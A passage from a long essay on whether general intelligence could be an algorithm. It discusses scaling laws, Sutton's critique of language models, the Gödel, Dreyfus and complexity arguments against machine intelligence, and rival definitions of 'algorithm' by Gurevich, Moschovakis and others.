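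The 2022 paper also had a mistake. Its team estimated the best split in three ways, and the formula disagreed with the other two. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives an example. For Gopher's budget, the formula gave a best size of 40 billion parameters, while another of the 2022 paper's methods, applied to a different collection of text, gave 73 billion.

*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) refitted the formula to data points recovered from the original paper's plots and got roughly E = 1.817, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366. With these constants, the best size for Gopher's compute budget is about 72 billion parameters, which removes most of the conflict. The replication also found that the original margins of error were far too narrow for the number of models in the experiment.

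The corrected formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla and 1.89 for the model with ten times as many parameters and training tokens. The original prediction for the larger model, 1.81, is slightly below the corrected value of E, the lowest loss that any model could reach. A small error in the constants can matter a great deal in extrapolations far beyond the experiments. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter only minimises the loss for a given training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model with much more training, since it costs less to run.

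Above all, the formula predicts loss, which is an average over everything in the text. A drop of 0.01 might mean that the model has learned to follow an argument or that it has memorised more football results, and the formula doesn't distinguish between them. Patel's Skeptic makes the same complaint about tests that mostly reward memory. Gwern wrote in 2020 that he didn't know what abilities another 30% reduction in loss would bring, and knew of nobody who did. Some abilities have even got worse with scale, which is known as inverse scaling. The smooth curve is good evidence that larger models will predict text better, but not that they will become general.

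### Sutton against the scalers

Sutton doesn't treat *The Bitter Lesson* as a reason to scale up language models, though many people cite it as one. When Patel asked him about this in a September 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton*, he agreed that language models use massive computation, but said that they are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge and that they scale only "up to the limits of the Internet". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would be another case of the bitter lesson.

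Sutton argues that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen in the world. He also argues that it has no goal, because predicting a token doesn't change anything outside the model, and that it can't improve once it is in use, because nothing in the conversation shows whether it said the right thing. Squirrels learn about the world without any examples of correct behaviour, and he thinks anybody who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

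Patel replied that people do learn by imitation. Someone in the Arctic can't work out from scratch how to hunt a seal and prepare the meat safely, so they have to copy their elders. Sutton accepted the example but called such learning a small addition to trial and error. Another critic, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, accuses Sutton of essentialism, meaning that he declares language models incapable of things they visibly do.

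Sutton is right that a language model's weights normally stay the same in use, and that this is a serious difference from animals. But he overstates the case when he says the model has no right answer to learn from. At every step of training, the right answer is the token that came next, and the model changes when it gets that token wrong.

Patel also said in the interview that supporters of scaling would now agree that most future computation will go into learning from experience. He said they expect to start from a language model because it already gives reasonable answers some of the time, and rewards can reinforce those answers. His *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, released about a week later, argues that the lesson favours the technique that makes the best use of growing computation, which isn't necessarily the one that uses the most. According to StationLM's summary of that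 episode, he borrowed a comparison between human text and fossil fuels from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, on the grounds that fossil fuels are limited but using them didn't lead civilisation to a dead end.

Sutton answered in the interview that starting with human knowledge need not be bad, but that in practice researchers get attached to it and lose to more scalable methods. Go provides evidence for both positions, since AlphaGo became superhuman after starting from human games, and its successor AlphaZero became superhuman without them.

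Tsvi objects to a different use of the lesson, which is to conclude that computing power matters and clever algorithms don't. He argues in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* that Sutton was comparing general methods with hand-written knowledge, and that somebody still has to come up with the general methods. This is clearly the better reading, since Sutton himself wants a method that language models don't yet use. It leaves open whether researchers already have all the methods they need, the subject of Tsvi's five-step argument.

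### Whether imitation has a ceiling

A model that learns by predicting what people write may never get much better than they are. In their dialogue, Demski told Tsvi that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped at around the human level. Tsvi replied that it wouldn't be odd, because humans produced the training data. Demski accepted that this defeated his argument as he had stated it.

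Text is limited in quantity as well as quality. Patel's Skeptic estimated in 2023 that a model able to write a good scientific paper might take 10^35 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, that would require about 6 × 10^17 tokens, some 400,000 times as many as Chinchilla had. The Skeptic put the shortfall at a factor of 100,000. The estimate of 10^35 is very rough, but doubling training efficiency a few times wouldn't close a gap that large.

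Demski's answer is that training no longer consists only of imitation, and he describes three ceilings, each higher than the last. Plain prediction is limited by what people can write in large quantities. The next method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has people compare a model's answers and trains it towards the better ones. Its limit is what people can recognise as good, and most of us can recognise a better chess move or poem than we could produce. The third method uses tasks that a program can mark, and in outline it works like this:

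1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a sum or a piece of code that has to pass certain tests.
2. Let it write out many attempts, including its reasoning.
3. Run the checker and keep the attempts that succeed.
4. Train the model on those attempts, so that it becomes more likely to reason in the same way.

In this simple form, step 4 can reuse the two equations above, with the model's own successful attempts as the text. The procedure is still short, and it no longer needs a person to have solved the problem first, but the model must succeed occasionally. If it solves a problem once in a hundred tries, 500 attempts will produce about five successes to learn from. A model that never succeeds will learn nothing, which is a good reason to begin with imitation.

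When Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton called mathematics a special case. He said that working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of planning, but that people have to learn about the physical world by observing it. The distinction is reasonable, but the Olympiad result still counts against the general claim that a system that began by imitating people can't have goals or go beyond them.

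Demski also thinks that a model could go beyond its sources without any checker, by combining facts that no single person has put together. He calls everything that follows logically from existing knowledge its "deductive closure". He adds to this what a model could infer from patterns, citing an experiment in which language models saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write its code. But he had also found that models explained textbook category theory well and then made basic mistakes when he asked for something slightly new. He hadn't tried this with the reasoning models of the time, which have themselves been superseded, so the example is weak evidence about current systems.

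The third method is weak where answers are hard to check. A program can run code against a set of tests in seconds, but no existing program can judge whether a new scientific concept was worth inventing, and a company's founder may wait years to find out whether an early decision was right. Demski expects the habits of reasoning that a model learns on checkable problems to carry over to other problems to some extent, but a simple learning procedure is enough only if they carry over to nearly all of them.

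## The view that no algorithm can capture intelligence

Minsky, Sutton and the people looking for a compact algorithm all assume that some program could be intelligent. Some philosophers, mathematicians and biologists deny this, or deny that anyone could produce such a program. They have four main arguments: that people don't live by rules, that mathematicians can see truths no program can prove, that the living world is too open-ended to model, and that learning human behaviour from data would take impossibly long.

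A brain is a physical object, so if a computer could in principle simulate its physics, some program would do what the brain does, however slowly. Anyone who argues that no algorithm could capture intelligence therefore has to find something in the brain that no computer could simulate. Showing that people could not write a rulebook for intelligence is a much weaker result than ruling out every algorithm, since nobody wrote the weights of a neural network either.

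### No rulebook for living

Turing (1950) reconstructs what he calls the argument from informality of behaviour: a person who lived by a complete set of rules would be no better than a machine, no such rules exist, and so people can't be machines. His example is a traffic light. Drivers stop at red and go at green, but a fault might make both lights come on together. Stopping may be safest, but that decision could cause some other difficulty later, which the rules would also have to cover. Turing agrees that nobody could write rules for every eventuality, even for traffic lights.

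Something could be a machine without having a complete set of rules for how to live. Concluding otherwise is like concluding that cats aren't animals because every dog is an animal and no cat is a dog.

Turing suspected that people find the argument convincing because they confuse rules of conduct with laws of behaviour. A rule of conduct is a precept that a person can know about and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". A law of behaviour is a law of nature applied to the human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Turing accepted the argument's logic when it is about laws of behaviour, because he thought a person is some sort of machine if and only if complete laws of this kind govern them. But the argument then has to assume that no such laws exist, which nobody can know, because we look for laws of nature by observation and can never say that we have searched enough.

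Turing backed this up with a small program on the Manchester computer. It used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another number within two seconds. Although the program followed exact rules, its behaviour looked lawless from outside, and he defied anyone to work out enough about it from its replies to predict its answers to new numbers.

The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus developed a stronger version of the argument, mainly in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). To apply a rule, a person has to know what counts as a case of it and when to make an exception. If this knowledge consisted of more rules, the person would need further rules for applying those, and so on forever. So at some point people must see what to do without applying a rule. Dreyfus thought they can do this because they have bodies, needs and a shared way of life, which a programmer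 can't enter as a list of facts.

He and his brother Stuart later described how this works in skills such as driving. A learner changes gear at the speed the instructor gave, while an experienced driver changes gear when it feels right, without thinking about the speed. If so, the AI researchers who interviewed experts were collecting rules the experts had stopped using.

Dreyfus also answered Turing's distinction. He accepted that the body obeys the laws of physics, but argued that these laws are not a program for thinking, since planets obey them too without calculating their orbits. He also argued that simulating the body in physical detail would take an impossible amount of calculation. Block's machine that tracks every particle in a person has the same problem.

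The best reply is that a computer's hardware carries out instructions without interpreting them, so the regress stops there. None of the exact rules a neural network follows mentions traffic lights, and whatever the network can do about them comes from its weights. Turing expected something like this. He suggested building a program like a child's mind and educating it, and said its teacher would often be largely ignorant of what was going on inside. The program's basic rules would stay fixed while what it learned kept changing, an arrangement he compared to the Constitution of the United States.

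The Dreyfus brothers recognised in the 1980s that neural networks might acquire skills without rulebooks, but objected that a network would generalise from its examples as people do only if its needs, body and brain structure were much like a person's. This claim is about inductive bias, so experiments can test it. Language models are evidence against its strongest form, since they have no body but can discuss a broken traffic light sensibly. But Dreyfus was mainly interested in the kind of skill needed to drive in traffic, which is different from the ability to discuss it.

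Cyc's history suggests that he was largely right about hand-coded common sense. But his argument rules out neither brains nor programs that learn.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that every sufficiently powerful consistent formal system contains statements that it can neither prove nor disprove. The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this makes minds different from machines. The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

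Penrose's clearest version is about computations that never stop. For instance, a program that searches for an odd number that is the sum of two even numbers will run forever, and mathematicians can see why. Suppose that a program A contains every method they could ever use to establish such things. The argument then goes like this:

1. List all programs that take one number as input, and call them C₀, C₁, C₂ and so on. Give A two numbers, q and n. If A stops, it has established that program C_q never stops on input n. Assume that A is sound, meaning that it is never wrong about this.
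2. Now always give A the same number twice. "Run A on n and n" is a program with one input, so it must be somewhere on the list. Call its position k.
3. Give this program the number k. Running C_k on k is then exactly the same computation as running A on k and k.
4. If that computation stopped, A would have established that it never stops. A is sound, so this can't happen, and the computation must run forever.
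5. We have just worked out that C_k never stops on input k, but A can't establish this, because A runs forever when given the question.
6. A therefore doesn't contain every method mathematicians can use. Since A could have been any sound program, no program contains them all.

Steps 1 to 4 are correct, and a computer could check them. The problem is in step 5. We have shown only that *if* A is sound, the computation never stops, and A might be able to prove that too. To conclude that it never stops, a mathematician must also know that A is sound. But A is supposed to be a complete description of the mathematician's own reasoning, so the mathematician would have to know that this reasoning never leads to a false result. The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this reply in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument.

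Mathematicians don't have that kind of certainty. Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be basic laws of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him that the laws led to a contradiction. The philosopher Paul Benacerraf argued in 1967 that a person might be a machine without being able to find out which one. The program could be too long for the person to understand, or to recognise as their own if they saw it written down.

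Turing had given a similar answer before Lucas wrote. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, which the University of Auckland's *Alan Turing* describes as the first public lecture to mention computer intelligence, he considered a machine that sorts provable formulas from unprovable ones. For some logical systems, such a machine must sometimes fail to answer, while a mathematician would look for new methods of proof and ought eventually to succeed. Turing asked for "fair play" for the machine. It could give an occasional wrong answer instead of none, and mathematicians also blunder when they try new methods. He concluded that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorems don't limit how intelligent a machine can be if it is allowed to make mistakes.

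In 1950 Turing added that a person can beat only one machine at a time this way, and that someone who beats one machine may be unable to beat a cleverer one.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can find and correct their mistakes, so A should describe what they would accept after careful reflection. This is reasonable for elementary arithmetic, but less so for the more powerful assumptions of set theory, which nobody has proved consistent without assuming something at least as strong. In his second argument, mathematicians suppose that they are the program A and then derive a contradiction. The philosopher David Chalmers answered in 1995 that a reasoner who is certain of its own soundness runs into a contradiction whether or not it is a machine. If so, mathematicians must give up that certainty to avoid the contradiction.

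Of the four arguments, this one most clearly covers every possible algorithm, since it would apply to a program nobody wrote and even to a perfect simulation of a brain. Penrose accepts this consequence and thinks the brain uses physics that no computer can simulate. With the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff, he has suggested that this physics operates in tiny tubes inside nerve cells. No experiment has found an uncomputable process there or anywhere else.

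Even if Penrose were right, the argument wouldn't show that machines lack general intelligence in the sense that matters here. Many people who can't follow the six steps above can still learn French or plumbing, and a machine that could learn both would be impressive even if it never stopped on input k.

### Systems too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) that engineers can't build a general intelligence because they can't model one. In outline:

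1. A machine with general intelligence would have to do what the human brain and mind do.
2. Computers can only run mathematical models, so somebody would have to produce a sufficiently accurate model of the mind, either by writing it or by fitting it to data.
3. The human mind is a complex system. Its parts and their interactions keep changing, energy keeps flowing through it, and its behaviour depends on its surroundings.
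4. Mathematics can't provide an adequate model of a system like that. Data don't solve the problem, because a sample of past behaviour doesn't represent what the system will do next.

They apply this to conversation. What counts as a sensible remark depends on what both speakers want and on everything they have said so far, and it changes with each new remark. A collection of old conversations is therefore a poor guide to the next one. One chapter is called "Why machines will not master human language".

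The third premise is plausible, and the fourth is true if an adequate model has to predict exactly what the system will do. Nobody can forecast the weather in Paris on a particular day six months from now. But weather models produce realistic storms, and an intelligent machine only needs to behave sensibly, without predicting what any particular person would do.

Turing made the same point about the nervous system, which he agreed is not a machine with separate, countable states. He compared it to a differential analyser, a mechanical calculator that works with continuous quantities and makes small errors. A digital computer couldn't predict the analyser's exact answer when asked for the value of π. But it could choose among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06, and an interrogator would find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

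The claim about language has held up poorly. The book appeared a few months before ChatGPT, and people now have long conversations with language models about situations that can't have been in the training data. The models make mistakes, some of them strange, but Landgrebe and Smith's argument implied that this approach would fail well before this point.

Their argument doesn't rule out brains, because evolution produced them without a model of how they work. The argument therefore concerns what people can model, and a program for intelligence could exist even if no engineer could derive it from a model of the mind. The second premise is also doubtful if it means that engineers must model a mind before they can build one, since people train neural networks without such a model.

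### Uses that nobody can list

The computer scientist Andrea Roli and the biologists Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman make a related argument in *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022). They start with what psychologists call affordances, the things an object allows someone to do. A screwdriver can turn a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or, tied to a stick, spear a fish. There is no complete list of its uses, because new ones appear as people have new aims and new objects to combine it with. There is also no rule for deriving the next use from the previous ones.

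They argue that algorithms can only work within a set of possibilities that somebody has defined in advance. They imagine a robot that has to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block, which it has been using as a paperweight. If its program represents the block as a paperweight, no amount of calculation with that representation will reveal that the block could also crack a coconut. An animal can discover new uses for things because it has to keep itself alive, so some features of its surroundings matter to it, whereas a robot's goals come from its designers.

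This is a problem for programs like Cyc, which can reason only with the categories their developers have given them. But a program doesn't need a list of uses to find a new one. It could represent the engine block by its shape, weight and hardness, and work out the effects of lifting, dropping or pushing things. With 20 basic movements, there are 20^10, or about 10^13, sequences of ten movements. If one of these sequences cracks the coconut, it is already in that set, even though nobody has labelled it "opening a coconut".

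The difficulty is then search. Trying 10^13 sequences would be slow, and a robot with more movements or a longer task would have far more to try. It needs a good sense of what is relevant, and Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman can fairly say that this is the ability they were asking about. They can also object that a designer chose the robot's movements, senses and goal. But an animal's movements, senses and hunger came from evolution, so this doesn't clearly separate robots from animals.

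The three do intend to exclude all algorithms, and they think living things do something that no algorithm does. To establish that, they would have to show that a computer couldn't simulate an animal and its surroundings. The lack of a complete list of uses doesn't show this, because a physical simulation doesn't contain such a list. If somebody simulated a chimpanzee, a rock and a nut accurately enough, the simulated chimpanzee could crack the nut with the rock even if the programmer had never thought of that use.

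### A proof that learning takes too long

The most recent of the four arguments comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), in which van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that nobody can create human-like intelligence by machine learning in a feasible amount of time. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that an algorithm for human behaviour exists. They deny only that anyone could feasibly find one by learning from data.

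They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can collect as many examples as she has time for of how people behave in different situations, without any errors in the data, and she can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. She has to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, for which:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation written as a string of n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of behaviours that a person might show in that situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is the chance that a behaviour picked at random from B is in B_s, and ε(n) is the amount by which the program has to exceed that chance. ε(n) can shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n.

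The requirement is very low. If there are two possible behaviours and only one is human-like, guessing succeeds half the time. With n = 10,000 and ε(n) = 1/n, the program has to be right only 50.01% of the time. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed on every attempt, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

The proof compares her task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver can sample pairs made up of a string of n bits and a yes-or-no answer, and must say which of two cases holds, with a promise that one of them does. Either some efficient program of at most k bits gets every answer right, or no program that short does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, a program's advantage over the coin can be at most 1/2^(n^(1−c)), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 10,000 and c = 0.5, this is 1/2^100, which is too small to detect.

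Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always met her requirement. Anybody could then use it to solve the puzzle quickly:

1. Give the method the puzzle's pairs, as if the strings were situations and the answers were human behaviours. Set K equal to k.
2. Test the program it produces on new pairs.
3. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program.
4. If that program clearly beats the coin, say that a perfect program exists. Otherwise say that none does.

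If a perfect program exists, the method must find a program that does better than chance reasonably often, and if none exists, no program of the permitted length can do detectably better than chance. Distinguishing 50.01% from 50% takes on the order of a hundred million test pairs, which is a lot but feasible.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the puzzle is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would provide fast methods for a huge class of other problems. Researchers have failed to find such methods for decades, and nearly all computer scientists believe that none exist. If they are right, Dr. Ingenia's fast method can't exist either. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that current AI systems are "decoys" that can't approximate human behaviour, however impressive they look. They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception.

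Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects that the proof by van Rooij and colleagues switches between two problems. They introduce Dr. Ingenia with data from human behaviour, but in step 1 of the proof her method has to learn from whatever pairs the puzzle supplies, and these could come from any source that a fast program can sample. A method could work well on human behaviour and fail on other sources. The theorem therefore shows only that no fast method can learn every source of data, and computer scientists have known something like that since the 1980s.

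Guerzhoy also points out that the same proof would work for recognising photographs. The mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a large collection of labelled pictures. Yet neural networks learned to label those pictures accurately more than a decade ago. The proof would also apply to the trivial task of deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

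Difficult types of problem often include easy cases. One standard puzzle is to decide whether each statement in a set can be labelled "true" or "false" so that a list of conditions is satisfied. No fast method is known that works for every such list, but a computer can solve the puzzle quickly if each condition involves only two statements. To show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, somebody would have to describe its structure mathematically, and nobody has. That structure is also far from arbitrary. For example, chess players nearly always make legal moves.

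A defender of the theorem could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains every kind of pattern, including unlearnable ones. Guerzhoy doubts that people can do this in their heads, since their working memory is small. They can do more with pen and paper, but then the data could include their notes, and a learner that sees the intermediate steps may have a much easier job. Hiding information can make a problem unlearnable. For example, nobody can learn to predict a message encrypted with a secret random key, but that doesn't show that ordinary human behaviour is unlearnable.

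Van Rooij and colleagues say their result sets a lower limit on how hard the real problem is, because real engineers have worse data than Dr. Ingenia. Guerzhoy answers that they made Dr. Ingenia's task easier in some ways but may have made it much harder by requiring her method to handle any source. This objection seems decisive against the theorem as a result about human-like AI. It doesn't show that learning human behaviour is feasible, and Guerzhoy doesn't claim that it does. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved that general intelligence is inevitable.

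Language models fit Guerzhoy's account better. By the Chinchilla formula, a large model typically gives the correct next token a probability of around 15%, while a random guess among tens of thousands of tokens would be right less than 0.01% of the time. This shows that some human behaviour can be learned well enough to predict it far better than chance, though it isn't a strict counterexample to the theorem, which is about what happens as situations get longer without limit.

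Children are an even clearer case, because they learn to speak and behave like the people around them in a few years, from very imperfect data. The theorem covers every learning method, so it would apply to children too if human behaviour were one of the hard cases. Evolution may have taken hundreds of millions of years to give children the right inductive bias. If so, the right bias makes the problem manageable, but we still don't know how hard it would be for engineers to find a suitable one.

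In *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Van Rooij and Guest repeat that no existing AI system can realistically have the general abilities of humans, because its makers had only a limited time to create it. They also accuse AI researchers of a history of mistaking their products for theories of the mind, or even for minds. They still think psychology and AI can help each other, for instance by studying the limits of computational models of thought. Radboud University's press release, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes the warning that research based on AI models will "never be an adequate substitute" for understanding human thought. Psychologists could accept that warning without accepting the theorem, because a machine could be generally intelligent and still think very differently from a person.

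## How definite a procedure must be

Whether a proposal counts as an algorithm for general intelligence depends on how much a procedure may leave open. AIXI is an exact equation, but no computer can evaluate it. Minsky's society of mind describes parts without fully specifying how to put them together. Gradient descent is a few lines of code that can't start until someone supplies a network and data. Knuth requires every step to specify exactly what to do, but that doesn't settle how big a step can be or who or what has to carry it out. Computer scientists disagree about this even for ordinary sorting programs.

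### Gurevich's three postulates

Yuri Gurevich, a logician who moved into computer science in 1982, noticed while teaching a programming language that different compilers interpreted it differently. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a particular machine.) He wanted an exact account of what a program does that didn't depend on the machine. Turing machines are exact, but they handle one symbol at a time, so anyone who translates a large program into a Turing machine loses sight of its main ideas. In *Sequential Abstract State Machines Capture Sequential Algorithms*, Gurevich proposes three postulates that he thinks every step-by-step algorithm satisfies:

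- **Sequential time.** The procedure has a set of states, some of which are starting states, and a rule τ that turns each state into the next. A run is a series X₀, X₁ = τ(X₀), X₂ = τ(X₁) and so on. A state includes everything that affects what happens next, so the state of a Turing machine includes the whole tape.
- **Abstract state.** Each state consists of some objects and some named functions and relations that connect them. The names stay the same throughout the run, and only the connections matter. A route-finding procedure, for example, works the same way whether the towns on the map have names or numbers.
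- **Bounded exploration.** There is a fixed, finite list of expressions, and if two states agree on the value of everything on the list, the procedure makes the same changes to both. Each step therefore looks at a limited part of the state, and the limit doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

Euclid's method satisfies all three. Its state contains the numbers a, b and d. If b is 0, the rule sets d to a. Otherwise it replaces a with b, and b with the remainder of a divided by b. If a = 12 and b = 6, the next state has a = 6 and b = 0, and the one after that has d = 6, which is the answer. Each step requires only a, b, the remainder and whether b is 0.

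Gurevich's example of a procedure that breaks the third postulate checks, in a single step, whether a network has any isolated points. It changes only one yes-or-no value, but it has to look at the whole network. Many descriptions of intelligence contain a step like this. For example, "Go through everything you know and pick out what is relevant" leaves out how to find the relevant part a little at a time.

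Gurevich proves that any procedure satisfying the three postulates can be matched step for step by an abstract state machine, a simple kind of program that uses only assignments, if-then choices and simultaneous execution. *Exact Exploration* (2024) still builds on this theorem.

He allows steps to be large, so an algorithm can multiply two matrices in a single step and leave the details to the implementer. This is convenient for describing neural networks, whose computation is mostly matrix multiplication. But the three postulates don't limit which operations an algorithm may take for granted. Reisig points out in *The Expressive Power of Abstract-State Machines* that these machines go far beyond what is computable. Consider a program with one instruction, "set the reply to a sensible answer to the question", which treats "a sensible answer to" as an available operation. The program satisfies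 all three postulates because it reads only the question, but we learn nothing about intelligence from it.

When Nachum Dershowitz and Gurevich derived the Church–Turing thesis from the postulates in 2008, they added a condition limiting the initial operations to basic arithmetic. The question about intelligence also needs a condition like this, because otherwise a single step could contain all the difficult work.

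### Mergesort without a machine

In *What Is an Algorithm?*, the mathematician Yiannis Moschovakis (2000) argues that an algorithm is what a set of recursive equations defines, meaning equations that define a function partly in terms of itself. He thinks it is a mistake to identify an algorithm with any machine, since machines only implement it.

His main example is mergesort, a standard way to put a list in order:

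sort(u) = u, if u has at most one item
sort(u) = merge(sort(first half of u), sort(second half of u)), otherwise

The function "merge" combines two sorted lists. It compares their first items, takes the smaller one, and repeats this with what is left until one list is empty, then adds the rest of the other list. To sort 7, 2, 9, 4, the method splits the list into 7, 2 and 9, 4, sorts these into 2, 7 and 4, 9, and merges them into 2, 4, 7, 9. This takes five comparisons, one for each half and three for the final merge.

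Mergesort needs at most n × log₂ n comparisons to sort n items when n is a power of two, and this is easy to prove. Merging two lists with n items in total takes at most n − 1 comparisons, because each comparison places one item and the last item needs none. Suppose the limit holds for lists of 2^k items. Sorting a list twice as long means sorting two such halves, which takes at most 2 × k × 2^k comparisons, and merging them, which takes fewer than 2^(k+1) more. The total is less than (k + 1) × 2^(k+1), so the limit also holds for the longer list. A list of 1,024 items therefore needs at most 10,240 comparisons.

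The proof doesn't specify which half to sort first. One machine might start with the left half, another with the right, and a third might sort both at once. Moschovakis asks which of these machines is the mergesort. If they all are, because they all implement mergesort, then mergesort must be something other than a machine. He concludes that mergesort is what the equations determine, and that the limit on comparisons applies to each machine because the machine implements mergesort.

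Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, agrees that recursive equations are useful for analysing algorithms but sees no good reason to call them algorithms. His example is the pair of equations x⁰ = 1 and x^(y+1) = x × x^y. A programmer would read them as instructions and work out 3² as 3 × 3 × 1. But in Moschovakis's theory, the equations get their meaning from a process that fills in x⁰ for every x, then x¹ for every x, then x², and so on. This process doesn't specify when to stop if you only want 3². Gurevich also complains that the theory doesn't seem to cover algorithms that run on many communicating computers.

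Moschovakis provides an example himself in which the equation alone isn't enough. Moschovakis (2014), in *What is an algorithm?*, discusses the following definition:

p(s, t) = 0 if s = 0, and p(s − 1, p(s, t)) otherwise

By this equation, p(1, 5) equals p(0, p(1, 5)). A computer that works out the inner part first never finishes, because it has to find p(1, 5) in order to find p(1, 5). A computer that works out the inner part only when it is needed returns 0, because s is now 0. Moschovakis makes the choice between the two methods part of the algorithm. This is reasonable, but it means that an equation that looks exact can still leave a decision to the builder.

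Both men spoke at a symposium on the question in France in 2011. In *What Is an Algorithm?*, Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, argues that both are right. He notes that each kind of description can model the other, and compares the situation to quantum mechanics, where particles behave in some ways like waves. In his view, an algorithm is both a machine and a set of equations, and neither fully describes it. This view seems adequate for practical purposes. Both accounts also build algorithms out of operations that somebody else has to supply, and this shared feature matters most for intelligence.

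### Chance, conversation and procedures that never end

Gurevich doesn't think anyone can define algorithms in full generality, at least for now, because people keep inventing new kinds. He borrows a comparison with numbers from his colleague Andreas Blass. Mathematicians began with whole numbers and later added fractions, negative numbers, complex numbers and several kinds of infinity, so "number" has no final definition. The concept of an algorithm has similarly grown to include parallel, interactive, distributed, analogue and quantum kinds. A definition that covers only classical step-by-step procedures would exclude much of what current AI systems do.

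Chance is the easiest addition. The training of a neural network usually starts from random weights, so the instructions don't fully determine the result. Gurevich treats a random choice as a message from outside the procedure. The procedure receives the result of a coin toss, much as a program might wait for a key press, and its instructions specify exactly how to use that result.

A chatbot or a robot also needs to receive information while it runs. Gurevich describes an interactive algorithm as one that can send and receive messages as it moves from state to state, and a distributed algorithm as a group of interactive algorithms that communicate. Minsky's society would fit the description of a distributed algorithm quite well if somebody wrote out its agents.

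Training also changes a huge number of weights at once. This doesn't break the third postulate for a network of fixed size, because a very long but finite list can name every weight. If the size can vary, the work per step has no fixed limit. A program could then update the weights one at a time, or one could use the separate axioms that Blass and Gurevich's *Abstract State Machines Capture Parallel Algorithms* gives for procedures that do many things at once.

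Gurevich also drops Knuth's requirement that an algorithm stop. The sieve of Eratosthenes, an ancient method for finding prime numbers, can produce them forever. Dropping the requirement suits general intelligence, since nobody expects a learner to finish learning.

He even includes methods that Turing machines can't carry out. The Greeks applied Euclid's method to lengths as well as numbers, by repeatedly cutting the shorter length off the longer one. With the side and diagonal of a square this never ends, because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both. A Turing machine can't take an arbitrary length as input, because its tape holds only symbols. If the brain's use of continuous quantities turned out to be essential to intelligence, its procedure could be a kind of algorithm that nobody has satisfactorily defined.

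A heuristic can be completely definite without guaranteeing a good result. Suppose a delivery driver has customers 1 km east, 2 km west and 5 km east of the depot, on one straight road, and always goes to the nearest remaining customer. The driver goes 1 km east, 3 km west and then 7 km east, for a total of 11 km. Starting with the western customer would have taken 9 km. The rule is still an algorithm for choosing a route, but not for finding the shortest one.

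A definite procedure that usually copes with unfamiliar problems would count as an algorithm for general intelligence, even if nobody could prove anything about how often it succeeds.

### Recipes and who follows them

In *What an Algorithm Is* (2016), Robin Hill, who works on the philosophy of computer science, defines an algorithm in ordinary language. She describes it as a finite, abstract and effective control structure with several parts, expressed as instructions, that achieves a given purpose under given conditions.

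Under this definition, an algorithm has to tell someone what to do, so a statement such as "intelligence is prediction" isn't one, even if it is true. An algorithm also needs a given purpose. For general intelligence, which has to cope with purposes the designer didn't foresee, that purpose could be to do whatever task comes in as input, just as a universal machine runs whatever program somebody loads.

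The philosopher Carol Cleland thinks computer scientists dismiss everyday procedures such as recipes too quickly. A cook has to judge when a sauce is thick enough, and Knuth objected to the same kind of vagueness in "a dash of salt". In *Recipes, Algorithms, and Programs* (2001), Cleland argues that the precision of Turing machine instructions is a myth and that everyday procedures specify actions more precisely. The instruction "print 0" doesn't specify a physical action, since making a mark in ink or magnetising a spot on a disk could count as printing 0. A recipe refers to physical things such as eggs, butter and heat, and a competent cook who follows it will reliably make a sauce.

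She is right that instructions are definite only for someone or something that can already carry them out. This also makes recipes a dangerous model for AI. An experienced manager can follow the instruction "Run the company sensibly", and a clever enough reader would need only a one-line recipe for general intelligence. But that reader would be supplying all the intelligence, as the scriptwriters do for Block's table of conversations. Gurevich assumes that a reader can understand the text of an algorithm without any special knowledge, and something like this is the right standard for a builder. The steps can be any size, provided that a machine that isn't already intelligent can carry them out.

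### Whether two programs are the same algorithm

The logician Richard Shore once asked for a definition of when two programs, perhaps in different languages, express the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue in *When Are Two Algorithms the Same?* that no such definition exists.

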